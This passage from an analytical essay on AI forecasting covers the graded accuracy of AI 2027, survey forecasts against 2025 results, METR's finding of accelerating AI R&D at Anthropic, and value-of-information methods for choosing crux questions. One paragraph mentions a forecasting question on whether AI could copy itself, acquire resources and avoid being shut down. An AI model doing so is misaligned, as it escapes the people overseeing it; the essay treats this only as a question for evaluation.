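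Of the graded measures, AI's speed-up of research is the closest to the proposed mechanism, and it was behind schedule. *AI 2027* predates METR's published finding that AI slowed developers down. The AI Futures Project later decided that its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025 had been too high, and put late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the AI 2027 side attributes the measure's very low grade mostly to this revised estimate, not to slow growth. That clarification is fair, but overestimating how much AI was already helping is still an error about the mechanism.

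By August 2026 the group estimated the overall pace at 70% to 90%, but it had also dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation, so progress had not necessarily sped up. It judged the scenario's mid-2026 section to be more of a miss because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as described.

Kokotajlo used the pace as a fourth way to date the automated coder. The scenario has it arriving at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 1.75/0.75, or 2.3 years, and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. He saw this as another interesting convergence with the three anchors, but he had both helped write the scenario and chosen the anchors' parameters. The calculation also assumes that the whole timetable stretches evenly. In the earlier grading, a pace of 65% put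 the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, and allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifted that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Good forecasts from opposite views

Near-term accuracy is also a poor guide to long-term accuracy. Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

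| Measure | When surveyed | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

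(Some participants had newer starting figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 came out while the survey was open.)

People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, but Epoch notes that the two beliefs don't have to go together. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks AGI is probably decades away. He and Lifland differ mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards it. If both expect the same score next year, the score can't show which of them is right.

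Forecasters with later timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Almost everyone underestimated revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold in a year when many participants had assumed it would double or triple. Epoch suggests collecting more data on AI's real-world effects, because forecasters had less to extrapolate from there than for benchmarks.

### A test of whether AI is speeding up its own development

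In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Mythos Preview showed that AI had begun to accelerate AI progress. He thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might also have resulted from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating.

METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. According to the findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz points out that the data from public systems alone could fit a single jump at Mythos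 followed by a return to the old pace, but the data from unreleased systems suggest a lasting change.

This was much better evidence than a single benchmark score, because a model in which AI doesn't help with research gives no obvious reason to expect such an acceleration without extra compute. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and was 1.4 when all developers' systems were included.

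Outsiders can't easily weigh the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who complained that the report "is missing too much".

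The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts sharply. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had put the probability of such an acceleration at about 4%. If a rival model had assigned it 40%, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and someone who had considered the two models equally plausible should now give the rival a probability of 91%. The three anchors had agreed less than three months earlier, but they shared a model that apparently made this outcome look very unlikely.

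The report also shows why the uplift anchor is fragile. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says that staff using the best internal system rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If this measured coding uplift, Kokotajlo's requirement of 20 would be less than one doubling away. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

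By contrast, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI to report that the length of real internal tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend imply. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. His data include little from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. Both findings could be correct, because a company's systems could improve quickly on an index of well-specified tasks while their usefulness in real research grew slowly. This pattern would support Erdil's reason for expecting a long wait.

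### Choosing questions in advance

Forecasters can look for questions whose answers should separate their models before the answers are known. For a forecast H, such as an automated coder by 2029, a simple measure of a question's value is the expected size of the change in its probability:

value of information = the sum of P(answer) × |P(H | answer) − P(H)| over all possible answers

Suppose a forecaster gives hypothesis H a 50% chance. One question has an 80% chance of a "yes" if H is true and 40% if it is false. A "yes" would raise the forecast to 67% and a "no" would lower it to 25%, so the expected size of the change is 20 percentage points. Another question has a 2% chance of a "yes" if H is true and no chance if it is false. A "yes" would raise the forecast to 100%, but the answer will almost certainly be "no", so the expected size of the change is only one point. Dramatic warning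 signs often make poor questions because they are unlikely to appear even if the hypothesis is true.

The Forecasting Research Institute used measures of this kind in its 2024 adversarial collaboration, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts as much as possible. The institute estimated each question's value of information to each person and its value of discrimination, which is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

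One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Even a good question about the next few years may therefore not settle a dispute about what happens later. Disagreements about takeoff dates may be easier to narrow, since the disputed events are closer.

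New data can also make a forecast less certain. The AI Futures Project said that a year of data should, on average, narrow the range of dates for the automated coder. But if progress turned out slower than expected, the remaining probability would spread over later years, when compute and staff grow more slowly.

A question also needs a clear way to determine the answer. In January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the time its author scored the prediction, AI had proved dozens of theorems, and the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

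### Observations on which the models differ

The models' structures imply different results for several things that researchers could observe before a takeoff.

| Observation | One expectation | The opposite expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress in 2027, with no faster growth in compute | Rises further, if AI's help with research keeps growing fast enough | Falls back, if AI's help levels off |
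| Algorithmic progress when compute growth slows | Slows in proportion, if experiment compute limits research | Continues, if AI labour can make up for scarce compute |
| Research output when AI labour grows tenfold and compute stays fixed | Rises several-fold | Hardly changes, if near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck |
| Length of real research tasks that AI can complete | Catches up with benchmark time horizons | Falls further behind them |

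The pace of progress at Anthropic may be the first of these tests to produce a result. Suppose half of normal progress comes from compute, which is still growing at its usual rate. Software must then improve three times as fast as usual for the total pace to double. If AI tripled research effort all at once, with no further increase, the growth law with φ and λ equal to 1 implies that the speed-up would fade as ideas got harder to find. If software efficiency normally triples each year, the total pace would fall from 2 times normal to about 1.3 times after six months and 1.1 times after a year.

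A forecaster who expects the speed-up to fade might give a 15% chance that the pace between October 2026 and October 2027 will be more than double the old rate, while one who expects growing feedback might give 60%. If it is, the likelihood ratio favours growing feedback by 4 to 1; if not, it favours fading by about 2 to 1. The two would have to agree beforehand on the index, the baseline and whether unreleased systems count, and Anthropic would have to let someone measure those systems again.
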